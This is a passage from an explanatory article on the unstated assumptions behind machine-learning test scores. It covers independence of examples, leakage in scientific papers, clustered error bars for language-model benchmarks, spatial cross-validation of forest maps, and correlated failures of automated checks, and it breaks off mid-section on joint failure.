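# Hidden modelling assumptions in machine learning and the failures they cause

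## The assumptions between a test score and a working system

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Spam filters, chatbots and systems that read medical scans depend on it. Developers usually judge such a system by running it on examples kept out of its training and counting the mistakes. The count is good evidence of how the system will do on more examples of the same sort. Concluding that it will work in a clinic or on a road requires further assumptions about where the examples came from, how much the world will change, and what people will do with the output. Developers seldom write these assumptions down, and when one of them is false, a system with an excellent score can fail badly.

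### From examples to a score

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the standard setup with a shopper who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good, and who has already tasted some mangoes. The inputs are colour and softness, each a number between 0 and 1, and the label is whether the mango is good. A model is a function from inputs to a predicted label. In this example, it marks off a region on a chart of colour against softness and predicts that every mango inside the region is good. A learning algorithm takes the colour, softness and label of each tasted mango and returns one model.

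To choose among models the algorithm needs a measure of error. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), is a number for how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over n examples is the empirical risk:

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Training, in its basic form, is a search through a chosen class of models for one with the lowest possible empirical risk. For a neural network, the class contains every function that the network can express with some setting of its weights.

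The shopper cares about mangoes that nobody has tasted yet. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when such learning works, represents them by a probability distribution D, which fixes how often each combination of inputs and label turns up. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a pair (X, Y) from that distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can calculate this number because D is unknown. The empirical risk on the training examples is an unreliable estimate of it, since the algorithm chose the model to make that risk small. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training and compute the average loss on those.

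Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give conditions under which the held-out figure is a fair estimate of the risk. The test set must be large enough and independent of the model, and its examples must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. When these conditions hold, a model that errs on 5% of 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so its risk probably lies between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. No direct test exists for the i.i.d. condition, which Freiesleben and Zezulka treat as a guideline for collecting data.

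That estimate applies only to D. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare held-out testing to a contract that covers a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, on the theory of neural networks, identify the main assumption of statistical learning theory as training and test data sharing a distribution, and note that their own treatment excludes changes of distribution by definition. In practice, researchers also mostly test on data from the training distribution. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, reviewed 195 papers from leading vision and language conferences between 2017 and 2021 and found that 175 used i.i.d. test data, while only 53 reported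 results on any other kind.

### The argument for release

Releasing a product relies on more than D. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of the reasoning as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. The usual inference is that the system will do its job, and it requires roughly the following assumptions. The shopper's mangoes show how each could be false.

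1. Test cases are independent of one another and of the training data. Mangoes from one crate ripen together, so a test on the crates that supplied the training fruit is easier than it looks.
2. Future cases come from the same distribution. The season turns, and the stall changes its supplier.
3. Using the model does not change that distribution. The stallholder notices which colours sell and starts picking the fruit earlier to get them.
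4. The labels and the sample stand for what people want. "Good" was the verdict of one taster who likes sour fruit, and the taster only ever bought mangoes that already looked promising.
5. The model's categories and dependencies fit the domain. Some mangoes are poor raw and excellent in chutney, and a label with two values has no place for them.
6. The score settles which rule the model has learned. If the dark mangoes in the sample were also the soft ones, a rule about colour and a rule about softness earn the same score.
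7. Where many copies of a system run at once, or several checks guard one decision, their failures are independent. A thousand shoppers with the same app will all buy from the same bad batch.

These premises depend on each other. If every future case came from D, two equally accurate rules would make mistakes at the same rate, so on average it would hardly matter which one the model had learned. It matters once the cases change, or once somebody needs the right answer for a particular patient. Held-out scores cannot distinguish between such rules, a situation that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. The safety margin also depends on whether failures are independent. Two checks that each miss one fault in a thousand will together miss one in a million if their misses are independent, but one in a thousand if they both miss the same faults.

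Hutchinson and colleagues divide the argument differently, listing six simplifications that turn the question of whether a model suits an application into a question about its accuracy on test data. Evaluators look only at consequences, reduce the setting to inputs and labels, and then ignore the inputs, so that a vision system's failure to detect a pedestrian on the pavement counts the same as its failure to detect one crossing the road. They also put every impact on a single numerical scale and average the values, treat all errors as equally bad, and assume that the test data are a good guide to the data in use. The criticism also applies to evaluations that go beyond accuracy. A robustness test, for example, typically drops only the last simplification.

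Stronger claims also require more assumptions. Claiming that one model beats another on similar data requires little beyond the sampling conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that using a model's scores for some purpose requires a decision rule that reflects what is useful, treats subgroups fairly and does not harm the wider system.

### What makes an assumption hidden

Engineers can use "assumption" to mean a requirement, a simplification or a guess. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) borrows a stricter definition from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. In this sense, an assumption is a premise used to support something, such as a conclusion or a decision, which loses some of its support if the premise is false. Nobody needs to have stated the premise, or even thought of it. For example, a developer may drop certain text sources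 from a language model's training data without giving a reason, and a safety specialist may later have to reconstruct the argument that the choice implies.

A hidden assumption is an unstated and unchecked premise needed to conclude from the evidence for a system that it will work. If the documentation says "we assume these patients resemble those at other hospitals", the assumption may be wrong, but it is no longer hidden, and a reader at another hospital can dispute it. Such statements are scarce in practice. The 22 practitioners whom Mothilal and colleagues interviewed mostly recorded assumptions informally, if at all.

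Some assumptions are built into the model, through the inputs it receives, the categories it can output and the class of functions it can express. Others come from the data and the evaluation, including how cases entered the sample, who labelled them, how the developers split training from test data and which metric they chose. Still others concern the users, procedures and other software around the model, and these are the hardest for developers to see. For medical uses of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, distinguish two kinds of assumption by how they can be tested. Analysts can test task assumptions, such as whether real patients phrase questions as the benchmark does, by collecting conversations. Testing outcome assumptions, such as whether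 patients follow the advice, requires evidence about what people do afterwards, which no improvement to the benchmark will supply.

### Why no method does without assumptions

Even a sufficiently general learner with enough data needs premises about the domain. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why with a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and arithmetic on these numbers wraps round, so 18 + 1 = 0. The learner observes that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it maps 0.

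The obvious rule is f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. Now consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits all three observations exactly, as f₁ does. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 on the nineteen-hour clock. Both rules have an empirical risk of zero, but they give different answers for the next case. In total, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations, and they are split equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0.

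The choice between f₁ and f₂ depends on a preference the learner had before seeing any data, called an inductive bias. Most people feel that f₂ is contrived. The standard defence of that feeling is that f₁ belongs to a small class, the 361 straight lines available here, and a rule from a small class is unlikely to fit by luck. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Statistical theory supports choosing a small class but doesn't determine which one, and the straight lines are a bad choice if f₂ is the truth. An inductive bias can take the form of choosing a class of models or of favouring some members of a class over others.

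The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this point. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so every learner's average accuracy over the four is 50%.

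David Wolpert, who originated these results in the 1990s, took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that reading, and their objection seems right. Giving all combinations equal weight amounts to assuming a world in which the past has no bearing on the future, and no algorithm can learn in such a world. Without any averaging, it is still true that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This weaker claim is enough to rule out a universal method.

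Real problems are not random. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) analyses structured problems in which a neural network can discover the relevant structure from its training data, which spares the designer much of the work of specifying it. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out a method that succeeds on every problem. But the finding does not establish that the next problem will be structured too. A good track record cannot establish that by logic alone either, because Ebtekar and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem in which whole past problems take the place of past examples, and reach the same conclusion. Wolpert, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), extends the point to testing. Scientists who prefer cross-validation, which scores a method repeatedly on data left out of the fitting,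 are assuming that some functions occur in the world more often than others.

A preference for simple models can conceal an assumption, though it is the bias most often thought to need no defence. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, and a common explanation is that training favours the simplest of the models that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect good prediction with the simplicity of a class of models, and that no theorem connects it with the properties of individual models that the newer accounts call "simple". Calling these properties "simple" makes a substantive claim about the world look like an old rule of method.

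Developers cannot remove assumptions, but they can choose and check them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend thinking of a standard learning algorithm as taking two inputs, the data and a model class that somebody selected for the task. Theory can then guarantee a result close to the best in that class. Whether the best is any good depends on the structure of the domain where the system will operate, meaning its dependencies, causes, categories and rates of change. Evidence about that structure has to come from knowledge of the domain.

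### Blaming a failure on an assumption

Systems also fail for reasons other than false premises. In a coding bug, the program departs from what its designers intended, as when a script swaps two columns. Random error occurs even when every premise is true. A model with a 5% error rate will make about 500 mistakes in 10,000 independent cases, with a standard deviation of about 22, so 520 mistakes would be unremarkable but 700 would call for an explanation. In an attack, someone chooses inputs to make the system fail. In an assumption mismatch, the software does what its designers specified and nobody is attacking it, but the design does not fit the circumstances.

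Car makers have built a similar distinction into their safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a component deviates from its specified behaviour, including both design errors and random errors, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Its companion, ISO 21448, covers "functional insufficiencies", which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) divides into gaps in the specification and limits of performance. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an insufficiency can lie dormant until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, turns it into dangerous behaviour. ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) adopts the same boundary in its safety case for a pedestrian-braking system. The boundary is partly a matter of convenience. Excluding attacks means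 assuming that nobody will try to fool the camera, and an attack can prove that assumption false.

To attribute an incident to an assumption, an investigator needs to show that the case for release relied on the assumption and that the assumption was false at the time. This is often easy, since a complicated system violates some assumption on most days. The investigator also needs to show that the failure would not have happened if the assumption had been true and everything else had been the same, which is harder.

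Medical chatbots are the closest thing to a worked example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models, all now well out of date, or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

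Raman and colleagues then broke down this gap by relaxing the benchmark's assumptions in turn. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when questions were in patients' words instead of doctors', and to 64% when the exchange also ran over several turns. They attributed the remaining 30 points, from 64% to 34%, to outcome assumptions, chiefly that users act on what the model tells them. They acknowledge that the split between the first two steps depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed. The last step is a remainder, so it would include the effect of anything they overlooked. The transcripts still provide some support for their attribution. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so relevant conditions were often lost between the chat and the participant's final answer.

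Sometimes researchers cannot restore a broken assumption and rerun the test, so they have to compare the pattern of results that each possible cause would produce. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test for image classifiers, and researchers worried that repeated use had tuned their models to its test pictures. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected a fresh set by the original procedure, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on it. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, tuning to the old pictures should have hurt newer models at least as much as older ones, but the newer models lost less. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled. This pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it does help distinguish between the two explanations.

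The same episode shows that a false assumption can be harmless for some uses. Years of reuse had certainly broken the independence between the models and the test set, yet the models ranked in the same order on the new photographs as on the old. Anyone who used ImageNet only to pick the better of two models would still have picked correctly. But a company that had promised its customers the leaderboard accuracy would have fallen far short of it, even on photographs collected by the same method.

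## Independence of examples

A model that errs on 5% of 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points only if the cases are independent. Let each example z consist of an input and its label. The examples z₁, …, zₙ are independent if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P₁(z₁) · … · Pₙ(zₙ)

Examples are independent if seeing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. They are identically distributed if they all have the same probability distribution. A shopper who buys one mango from each of ten unrelated stalls has independent examples, but they aren't identically distributed, because the chance of getting a good mango differs between stalls. If the shopper instead records the same mango ten times, the records are identically distributed but not independent, and together they contain no more information than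 one record.

Exchangeability is weaker than the i.i.d. condition because it requires only that reordering the examples leaves their joint probability unchanged. Suppose that in half the crates at a market each mango has an 80% chance of being good, and in the other half a 20% chance. A shopper picks a crate at random and takes two mangoes from it. Each is good with probability 0.5. If they were independent, both would be good with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. The mangoes are exchangeable because their order makes no difference, but they are dependent because they share a crate. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure, with a random choice of one distribution followed by independent draws from it.

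Exchangeability is enough for some purposes. If the test mangoes and the next mango are exchangeable, the test error is right on average as a forecast for the next one. But however many mangoes the shopper tastes from a single crate, the share of good ones settles near 80% or 20%, not the market's 50%. Exchangeability fails when order matters, as with readings from a machine that is wearing out. Sequential tests can detect some of these failures.

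Dependence usually comes from something that examples share. A hospital X-rays the same patient several times. Neighbouring patches of forest have similar soil and rainfall, and successive sensor readings come from a machine whose condition changes slowly. Chemists often make new drug candidates by altering a known molecule, so their databases contain groups of nearly identical molecules. Exam writers attach several questions to one text.

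When test examples depend on each other, the model's score is less certain than the usual formula implies. The score can also be too high if test examples depend on training examples, because the model can predict correctly by recognising a patient or place from the training data.

### Counting independent examples

Suppose that n test examples fall into equal clusters of m, such as m X-rays per patient, and that different clusters are independent. Let σ² be the variance of the model's loss on one example, and ρ the correlation between its losses on two examples from the same cluster. The variance of the average loss is the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(m − 1) covariances within clusters, each ρσ², divided by n²:

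Variance of the average = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent examples it would be σ²/n. Clustering therefore has the same effect as shrinking the sample by the factor in square brackets, and the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 X-rays come from 500 patients, 20 for each, and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the X-rays are equivalent to about 952 independent images. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of √10.5, or about 3.2. If the model is wrong on 5% of the images, the naive formula gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 0.71.

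Taking more X-rays of the same patients hardly helps. With 100 images per patient, the effective sample size rises only to 990, and it can never exceed 500/0.5 = 1,000. Spreading the original 10,000 images over twice as many patients would raise it to 1,818.

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the model's errors, not between the images. Two X-rays of one patient may look alike while the model's errors on them are almost unrelated, and the clustering then barely reduces the effective sample size. Analysts therefore have to estimate ρ from the results. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of cultural bias in language models, does this for 837 responses that shared prompts and countries. The correlation was 0.27 within a prompt and 0.19 within a country. In clusters of 20, even a correlation of 0.19 would divide the effective sample size by 4.6. The study's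 main effect was large enough to remain highly significant in an analysis that allowed for the clustering.

### Benchmark questions that share a text

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of correction to the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average over n questions, the clustered standard error is given by

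SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions about the same passage. When a model tends to get both questions right or both wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. The clusters can differ in size, and nobody has to estimate ρ separately.

Anthropic, where Miller worked on the method, has found that clustered standard errors on popular benchmarks can be more than three times the naive ones. An error that large can reverse a conclusion. If two models score 80% and 84% on 1,000 questions, and an analyst treats the scores as separate samples, the gap is about 2.3 naive standard errors and looks real. If the standard errors are three times as large, the gap is less than one standard error.

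Both models usually answer the same questions, so analysts can compare them more precisely question by question, which removes the effect of differences in question difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this to several models at once, using one random term for the passage and another for the question within the passage. The question term is essential because most of the gain in precision comes from matching answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), a software library, instead resamples whole clusters many times and measures how much the score varies. It can also treat repeated answers to one question as a cluster, which is useful now that developers often run each question several times.

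Practice has lagged behind the methods. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and criticises AI companies for publishing error bars without explaining what they show. The usual formulas are also a problem for small benchmarks because they rely on the central limit theorem, which concerns averages over many examples. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that with fewer than a few hundred examples they usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically. When questions are clustered by passage, the number of passages matters too, so 600 questions about 30 passages should count as a small benchmark.

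The error bar on a benchmark score is usually calculated as if the questions were drawn at random from a larger pool, but few benchmarks are built that way. Someone who cares only about these exact questions, as with a fixed licensing exam, doesn't need to account for uncertainty from sampling questions.

### A map of African forests

Wider error bars do not correct a score that is too high. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how large this error can be in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Climate researchers use maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare, to estimate how much carbon forests hold. Two standard maps of the tropics had good reported accuracy but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa.

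Ploton and colleagues assembled inventories from 113 logging concessions in five countries, covering 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. They averaged biomass over one-kilometre squares and discarded squares with too little forest, too few plots or other problems, which left 28,225. They then trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

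In ordinary cross-validation, with the squares divided at random into ten parts and each part held out in turn, the model appeared to explain 53% of the variation in biomass (R² = 0.53), with a typical error of 19%. When the squares were grouped into 44 clusters, each no more than 150 km across, and whole clusters were held out, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26%. Predicting the average biomass everywhere would have given an error of 27.7%.

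In a further test, Ploton and colleagues varied the distance between training and test squares. For each of 1,000 test squares, they deleted all training squares within a given radius, retrained the model and predicted again. R² was about 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 with a 50 km radius and practically zero beyond 100 km. To separate the effect of distance from that of unfamiliar conditions, they replaced any test square whose climate or satellite readings fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

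Biomass in the region is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so it is easy to predict for a square close to a surveyed one. A model given only map coordinates did about as well as the one with all 36 variables, and another model could predict a square's location from those variables to within about 25 km. The random forest seems to have used satellite and climate data mainly to identify where a square was. A standard check for spatial patterns in its remaining errors would not have revealed the problem, because the model had already fitted those patterns.

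The problem extends beyond forests. A global map of nematode worms had a reported R² of 0.86 using 73 predictors, and Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 on the same data using coordinates as the only predictors.

### Splitting by group, place or time

The usual remedy is to keep related examples on the same side of the split. For data with clear groups, the procedure is:

1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use, such as a patient, a machine or a hospital. This is the group.
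2. Label every example with its group, and merge groups that overlap, such as two records for one patient.
3. Assign whole groups to the training or test set.
4. Fill in missing values, rescale variables and choose features using the training set alone.
5. Train the model, score it on the held-out groups, and use the groups as clusters when calculating the standard error.

In cross-validation, the analyst repeats the last two steps until every group has had a turn in the test set.

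Places have no natural groups, so analysts plot how different two measurements tend to be against the distance between them, a graph called a variogram, and find the distance at which the curve levels off. Blocked splitting cuts the map into pieces larger than this distance and holds out one piece at a time. It is simple, but points on either side of a border are still close together. Buffered splitting, which deletes the training points in a circle around each test point, guarantees a minimum distance but requires a new model for every test point and radius. Ploton and colleagues had to run their model 16,000 times.

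For time-ordered data, the training period should end before the test period begins. If each label covers the 30 days after its example, the two periods should be at least 30 days apart, or the last training labels will depend on events in the test period.

The choice of group determines which claim the score can support. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, forecast faults on 72 machines in nine factories. They used 43 machines for training, 14 for tuning and 15 for testing, with no machine in more than one set, and predicted with 82% accuracy whether a fault would occur in the next 30 days. Because all three sets drew on the same population of factories, the result is evidence about new machines in those factories but does not establish how well the model would work at a new site, as Poland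 and colleagues acknowledge.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Too much distance between training and test data can also make an accuracy estimate wrong. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied to Ploton and colleagues that a map's accuracy is the error averaged over every square on it. To estimate it, researchers should take measurements at randomly chosen squares. If every square has a known, non-zero chance of selection, the estimate is sound however much neighbouring squares resemble one another, because the random selection provides the independence. Some test squares will be next to training squares, but only in the same proportion as squares across the whole map. Spatial cross-validation tests the model only far from its training data, so it misrepresents the accuracy of any map with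 data points throughout.

Wadoux and colleagues tested the argument on a large area of the Amazon, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so they could calculate any model's real error. For each of three sampling designs, they drew 500 training squares and repeated the draw 500 times. Testing on fresh random squares gave the right error on average. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly right when the training squares were evenly or randomly spread, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error, and the buffered one did so severely under every design.

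One reply is that the two sides are measuring different things. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) distinguishes a map's accuracy from a predictive model's performance, which researchers often have to judge without a representative sample. Wadoux and colleagues had already objected that nobody has explained what validating a model means if it doesn't mean validating its map. The objection has some merit, but much less once researchers specify where they will use the model next.

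Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) build on that idea in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. They treat filling gaps between data points and extrapolating to a new region as two ends of a continuum. They place a task on it by comparing the distances from map squares to their nearest training point with the distances between neighbouring training points. If the two sets of distances are similar, the model only has to fill small gaps. They then choose test folds whose distances from the training data match those of the map squares. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a version that holds out one point at a time and excludes other points until the distances match.

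Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with additional sampling designs. Matching distances gave reliable estimates for random, biased and clustered samples. But when the model had to predict for a separate region, every form of cross-validation overestimated its accuracy, because no split of the training data could reproduce conditions missing from it. They recommend limiting both the predictions and the accuracy figure to areas that resemble the training data. They also report that later simulations, including one in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), confirmed that random splits overestimate the accuracy of models trained on clustered samples and that spatial splits underestimate accuracy unless the clustering is strong.

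This largely resolves the dispute. In the African study, an R² of 0.53 is reasonable for squares beside a surveyed one, and an R² near zero is reasonable for squares more than 100 km away. The surveyed squares form dense clusters with large gaps between them, so the random split gave a poor estimate of accuracy across the whole map. Ploton and colleagues mapped the expected R² of each square based on its distance from the nearest data, which is close to what Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend. Similarly, a clinic can legitimately train on its current patients' earlier readings to predict their readings next month, but testing the model on those patients would be misleading if the clinic planned to use it on new ones.

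### Leakage across the sciences

Using related examples for both training and testing is one form of leakage, in which the model receives information during training or testing that it will not have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts the leakage errors found in scientific papers into eight types.

| Type of leakage | How it happens |
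|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data. |
| Joint pre-processing | They fill in missing values or rebalance the classes before splitting the data. |
| Joint feature selection | They choose the input variables by looking at the test data as well. |
| Duplicates | The same example appears in both training and test data. |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include a stand-in for the answer, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure. |
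| Temporal leakage | The training data include events later than the test cases. |
| Non-independence | Training and test examples come from the same people or from related units. |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases of autism. |

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because it also inflates scores. This stretches the term, since leaving out hard cases does not pass any information to the model. They count non-independence as leakage only when the scientific claim is about cases without the same dependence. They also call non-independence a hard problem in general, because researchers may not know how their examples are related and cannot design a split to account for connections they haven't thought of.

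Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. Out of 124 papers, they selected the 12 that used a train–test split and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and found no errors in the other eight. Three of the four had problems with imputation, the filling in of missing values. One imputed the training and test data together, and two incorrectly reused a dataset that already contained imputed values. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

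After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Another of the 12 papers, free of leakage, had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUC of 0.85 was wide, from 0.66 to 0.95.

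Leakage is common well beyond political science. The 2023 survey counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list drew on 41 reviews, at least 11 of which reported non-independence. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample. The rates vary widely, from 156 of 171 papers in a review of legal research to 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging. Reviewers may also choose to look where they suspect problems, so the list can't be used to calculate a rate for science as a whole. Some affected papers may still reach true conclusions, even though their evidence is flawed. Kapoor and Narayanan have proposed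 model info sheets and helped to write a checklist called REFORMS to catch such errors before publication.

### Near-copies in drug data

In drug research, models that predict how strongly a small molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein are usually trained on the PDBbind database and tested on the CASF benchmark. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared the protein, the ligand and the ligand's position in every training and test example, and found nearly 600 closely matching pairs, involving 49% of the test set.

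Graber and colleagues then wrote a simple look-up program that finds the five training examples most similar to each test example and averages their binding strengths. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, competitive with some published deep-learning models. When they removed the matching examples and other redundant ones from the training data, the look-up's correlation fell to 0.653. They also retrained two leading models, Pafnucy and GenScore, on the filtered data. Pafnucy's performance dropped almost to the level of the look-up, while GenScore's dropped much less.

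The filter may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because it removes a similar training example only if its binding strength is also close to that of the test example. It therefore removes neighbours that would have helped a prediction and keeps those that would have misled it. The 0.653 also shows that similarity is still informative after filtering. A chemist adjusting a known drug can make good use of that information, but the original scores are misleading for someone seeking a drug for a protein unlike any in the database.

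Such data is hard to separate because both proteins and ligands can resemble others in the data. The *Addendum* to the paper on DataSAIL, a program that searches for the split with the least total leakage, compares several splits of the same data on a scale where lower is better. Splitting by ligand alone scored 0.63, by protein alone 0.54, and by both 0.43. LP-PDBBind, where LP stands for "leak-proof", scored 0.45. It allows up to 50% sequence similarity between proteins in the training set and those in the other sets, and up to 99% similarity between ligands. It is still much stricter than the standard split, and *HonestAffinity* (2026) notes that the correlations of several published models drop by 0.10 to 0.20 on it.

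A related benchmark, LIT-PCBA, tests whether a program can pick out the molecules that act on a given protein. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both the training and the validation data when differences in three-dimensional arrangement were ignored. Their baseline does no learning and ranks molecules by their similarity to the active molecules in the training data. For the median protein, the top 1% of its ranking contained 4.15 times as many active molecules as expected by chance, the same figure as for two leading deep-learning methods.

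Huang and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark rewards memorising or the deep-learning methods have no measurable advantage over simple similarity. But the two deep-learning methods had higher means, 4.66 and 5.21 against 4.35 for similarity. Four of the 15 proteins also had six or fewer active molecules in the validation set, too few for a stable comparison.

Better data splits have not solved the problem of overlap between training and test sets, because they help only if researchers use them. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) finds that this overlap still makes it nearly impossible to compare binding models rigorously, and that standard splits for several popular datasets do not seem to be widely used.

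### What theory can still guarantee

For data in a sequence, learning theorists can replace independence with the weaker assumption that the process is mixing, meaning that events become nearly independent as the time between them grows. A standard proof cuts the sequence into blocks and uses every other block. If the gaps are long enough, the blocks used behave almost like independent examples. The usual bounds on a model's error then hold with the number of these blocks in place of the number of examples, plus a small allowance for the remaining dependence.

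If the dependence between hourly readings practically disappears after 50 hours, 10,000 readings can be divided into 200 blocks of 50 hours. The proof uses 100 of these blocks at a time, so the guarantee is roughly as strong as for 100 independent examples. The figure of 100 is cautious. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further hour, the effective sample size for estimating an average is 10,000 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or about 526.

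These guarantees usually assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. They also depend on how quickly the dependence fades, and one year of data cannot show whether events a decade apart are related. The correlation between two mangoes in the same crate is the same however many others come between them, so the guarantees do not help the shopper with a single crate, who needs to open more crates to learn about the market.

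## Independence of failures

Failures in use can depend on each other even when every test example was an independent draw. If driverless taxis need outside help on 1% of trips, a fleet will need it about 100 times in 10,000 trips. Those 100 requests could come on 100 different days or all on one evening. The rate would be the same, but a small support team could cope only if the requests were spread out. Engineers use the term "common cause" for an event that makes many components fail or request help at once.

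### The arithmetic of joint failure

In an invented example, three automated checks guard one decision, and each misses 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 faults. But if all three checks miss the same 2% of faults, perhaps because the developers trained them all on photographs taken in daylight, they fail together about once in 50 faults, 160 times as often. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because each can still miss 5% of faults overall.

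Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a general formula. If a share π of cases defeats every check, and on the rest each check errs independently with probability α₀, then m checks all fail with probability

π + (1 − π) · α₀ᵐ

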